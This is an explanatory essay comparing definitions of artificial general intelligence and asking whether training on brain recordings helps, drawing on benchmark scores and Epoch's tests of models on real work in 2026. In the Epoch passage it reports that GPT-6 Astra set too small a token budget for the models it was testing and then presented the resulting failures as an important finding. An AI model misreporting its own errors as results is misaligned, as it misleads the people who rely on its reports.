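Training on brain recordings has so far improved language models slightly or not at all. Whether small gains are worth pursuing depends on what developers want to build, and many say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition. Some definitions refer only to what a system can do, others to how it learns, and a few mention the brain. The choice of definition can have legal consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in October 2025 so that a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

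### Definitions by performance

Under the benchmark definition, a system is AGI if it performs at human level on a broad set of benchmarks. Much of its appeal dates from 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 performed at human level on a range of professional and academic benchmarks. Donoso cites that result to explain why people increasingly see foundation models as candidates for AGI.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* states the idea more exactly. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families such as reasoning, learning and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result in each family. The system reaches a given level only if it clears a threshold in every family:

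$$\min_{B \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, B) \;\geq\; \theta_f \quad \text{for every family } f$$

*F*(π, *B*) is the score of system π on test *B*, 𝓑<sub>f</sub> is the set of tests in family *f*, and θ<sub>f</sub> is the threshold for that family. Using the worst result stops a system from making up for failure in one area with high scores in another. The paper reserves the label "AGI" for systems that reach human-level scores and also keep improving themselves.

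*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed the best-known scale. It rates a system on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, and "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. As of September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT one level below Competent.

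The first principle in "Levels of AGI" is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. The paper argues that transformers succeed without learning as people do, so AGI does not inherently need brain-based processes or benchmarks. A footnote adds that measures of process may become relevant to future definitions as researchers get better at working out what happens inside networks. For now, brain similarity is not part of the definition, though a developer could still use brain recordings to reach one of the paper's levels.

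OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also doesn't depend on how a system works inside. It is stricter than the benchmark definition in one respect, because doing a job means finishing it, not just answering questions about it. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also worry that, under economic measures, companies might have to deploy a system before it could count as AGI, even though laws or social attitudes could delay deployment for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

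### Human abilities as a checklist

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate, to choose ten abilities that make up this standard. It scores each ability out of ten points, using adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people.

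GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 on this scale, although it was the model that OpenAI had described as human-level on professional and academic benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
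| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

If the total were the lowest score instead of the sum, as in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, GPT-5 would get zero because it could not store new memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately because a system might pass a general task with a "compensatory" strategy, using a strength to get around a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories might reread its notes before every answer. This brings the definition slightly closer to one based on how a system does something.

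Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set this concern aside in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework. They take ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty. They deliberately take no position on the mechanisms a system uses, and they think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI and that AI systems probably have processes people lack. Brain research therefore helps decide which abilities to test, but a system gets no credit for resembling the brain.

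A further problem, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, is that nobody has established whether tests designed for people measure the same property when adapted for machines. For example, people who can repeat longer lists of digits also tend to reason better. But a transformer keeps the whole list in its input, so a perfect score may not be evidence that it reasons well.

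If a model's activity during a reasoning test resembled activity in the brain regions that people use for the same test, that would be some reason to interpret its score as we would a person's. Most of the recordings needed for this comparison don't exist, because the tasks in public data sets rarely engage the brain's reasoning regions. Researchers could more easily check whether models that do well on a test also do well on the other tasks that high-scoring people tend to do well on, which requires only behavioural data.

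### Definitions by learning, and by the brain itself

Other definitions emphasise learning. Morris and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for whom an AGI can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can, rather than being specialised. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, suggested a "robot college student test", which a system would pass by going through college. Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, noted that language models failed it because their knowledge was fixed after training.

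The brain is more relevant to these definitions than to the benchmark definition, because people learn language from far less text than models do. But a developer who wants to copy that ability needs to know how the brain learns, and brain scores don't measure that.

Donoso distinguishes functional from structural AGI. Functional AGI performs the brain's functions across a wide range of tasks, at the level of a knowledgeable person. Structural AGI replicates the brain's structure, or uses an equivalent architecture, so that it can acquire its own knowledge and develop abilities up to the human level. He thinks functional AGI is easier to attain and that training on brain recordings could bring current models closer to it.

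Of these goals, only structural AGI seems to include resemblance to the brain, and whether it does depends on what "equivalent" means. If an architecture is equivalent when it can learn whatever a person can, structural AGI is a definition by learning, and a system could meet it without resembling the brain. If an equivalent architecture has to work as the brain does, brain similarity is part of the goal. Even then, predicting fMRI responses would be a weak test, because networks with very different architectures can predict them about equally well.

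The physicist Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, the earliest known use of the term, required AI to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". A system could meet that requirement without resembling the brain in any other way.

| Definition of AGI | What a system has to do | What brain similarity could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark definition | Reach human level on a broad set of tests | Nothing required; possibly a means |
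| Morris and colleagues' levels | Match a set percentage of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Nothing required; possibly a means |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Match a well-educated adult on each | Possibly a diagnostic of what a test measures |
| Economic work | Outperform people at most valuable work | Nothing required; possibly a means |
| Learning | Learn as broadly or efficiently as people | A means, mainly by copying how the brain learns |
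| Functional AGI | Perform the brain's functions on many tasks | Possibly a means |
| Structural AGI | Have the brain's structure or an equivalent | Part of the goal, if "equivalent" means working alike |

### Benchmarks and real work in late 2026

By the benchmark definition of AGI, the best systems have come very far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's earlier puzzles. OpenAI gives a lower score, 72.6%, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well the model operates a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that most new benchmarks now last only months before models reach top scores.

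Scores also vary between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but scored 164 on the software part, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led in November on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that it too was weak at software engineering. GDPx's makers chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, including government and real estate, so a high score does not measure performance on "most economically valuable work".

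Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

An October round with slightly older models helps to explain these failures. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against a list of things an employee would have to get right. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the items the models met may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could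 not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

The researchers give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmarks often compare a model with earlier models instead of people, favour tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes resemble what developers trained the model to do. Without human scores on the same test, nobody can say whether a model has reached "human level" on it, so high scores alone don't satisfy the benchmark definition of AGI.

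### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that it does, under the subtitle "The evidence is clear". Johnson reports for the University of California that the argument goes back to the Turing test. That test takes no account of what a machine is made of or how it works, so on this view brain scans add no evidence about whether a machine has human-level intelligence.

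*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply in the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, rejects the evidence. It argues that benchmarks test particular skills under controlled conditions, while the original idea of AGI was generality. Good scores may show an increasingly close approximation of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Marcus himself, who has long criticised claims about language models, defines AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and as resourceful and reliable as a person's.

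Economic definitions give a different reason to say that AGI does not yet exist. *Do we already have AGI?* takes OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and says this is clearly false today. Some people respond that models are already intelligent enough and need only better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The article answers that models also seem to lack some skills, and that if AGI needs scaffolding nobody has built, it does not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test whole systems, including their tools. They concede that a model then seems to grow more intelligent when engineers improve the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

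Later models have made some observers more willing to say that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here, according to the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space. The ARC Prize team, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, was more cautious. MindStudio, an AI software company, reports that the team called the model's result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

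In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor who studies entrepreneurship, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He uses a limited definition of AGI, as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He asked the model to recreate a hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was a dull series of web pages with tests, and its second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but noticed none of them itself.

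Much of this disagreement concerns which people an AI has to match. Epoch compared models with its own employees, who are specialists doing their usual work. Most adults with a secondary education would also fall short of Epoch's standard for a research article or a data-centre analysis. A system could therefore fail all of Epoch's tasks and still beat the median person on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. It could also pass the tests and be a poor employee, because a job involves many tasks and a worker who needs constant checking saves little time.

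### Is the brain at most a shortcut?

If AGI means human-level scores on a broad set of benchmarks, one simple argument against relying on the brain is that systems whose developers give no sign of having used brain recordings already top many benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Developers evidently don't need to aim for brain similarity to reach such scores, so at most it could get them there sooner or more cheaply. Since new benchmarks last only months, it couldn't save much time either.

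This argument is strong for the abilities that benchmarks already measure but weaker for others, because a method that has produced much progress may still fall short of AGI.

People who want AI to learn from the brain answer that benchmarks omit what people do best, which is learning from little data, coping with unfamiliar situations, and completing real work. There is evidence for each complaint. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and the models that led Epoch's index in November failed Epoch employees' tasks. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

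Critics can accept all of this and still see no need for brain recordings, because researchers can test each of these abilities through behaviour. They can measure learning from little data by limiting a system's practice. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* accounts for robustness by limiting how far a score may drop when the tests change slightly. Epoch's researchers tested performance on real work by having people grade the results. Each omission calls for a better behavioural test, and a system that passed it would have the ability whether or not its activity looked like a brain's.

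The defenders' best remaining argument is that brain data could help build AGI. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and Fable 5.2 did not notice that its course was dull. Both look like failures to monitor one's own work, a kind of metacognition that Mineault and colleagues suspect human text leaves out. Brain recordings of people checking their work might supply it. But models also improve without such data. Epoch's researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If ordinary development keeps making models good enough for more tasks, new brain data would have to be very useful to justify the time needed to collect it.

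### Could similarity be evidence of generality in itself?

Any test covers a limited number of tasks, but a general system must also handle tasks that nobody tested. We don't normally test people for generality. An employer assumes that a new employee could learn to use an unfamiliar program, partly because other people with the same kind of brain can. If an AI system worked as the brain does, the same inference might apply to it, and its similarity to the brain would be evidence of generality beyond its test results.

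With *G* for a general system, *T* for its test results and *S* for similarity to the brain, the condition is

$$P(G \mid T, S) \;>\; P(G \mid T)$$

Suppose 20 models have the same test results, and ten of them closely resemble the brain. If eight of those ten later handle new kinds of task well, but only four of the other ten do, brain similarity has helped predict which models would do well, which the test results could not. Similarity would be no help if six models in each group did well.

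No study of language models' brain similarity and ability has made this comparison. A correlation between similarity and leaderboard scores does not answer the question, because similarity may only reflect what the leaderboard already measures. The link between similarity and capability also weakens among competent models, which is discouraging. Dapello and colleagues' vision networks became harder to fool, which ordinary accuracy tests can miss, but the gain did not extend to new kinds of object, where generality would matter.

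Inferring one person's abilities from another's also depends on their whole brains being similar. Brain-similarity scores for language models usually measure resemblance to the language network, which people use little for reasoning, so a high score could hardly show that a system can plan a project or learn a trade.

Reasoning from the brain has already led to some misleading predictions about AI. In Musser's 2024 article, the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher said of language models, "We shouldn't expect them to be able to think", because they were only language processors. Her argument was reasonable, since people who lose their language areas can often still reason. Two years later, models developed from those language processors had near-perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics tests. Kanwisher may have been right about systems trained only to predict text, because developers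 have since added extensive training on solving problems. But the brain's separation of language from reasoning was a poor guide to what engineers could train the same kind of network to do.

Brain similarity might be more useful if test results became unreliable, for example because a model had seen the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues propose keeping the test questions private and having outsiders check the results. Researchers can also look inside the model, without comparing it to a brain, to find out whether it recalled an answer or worked it out.
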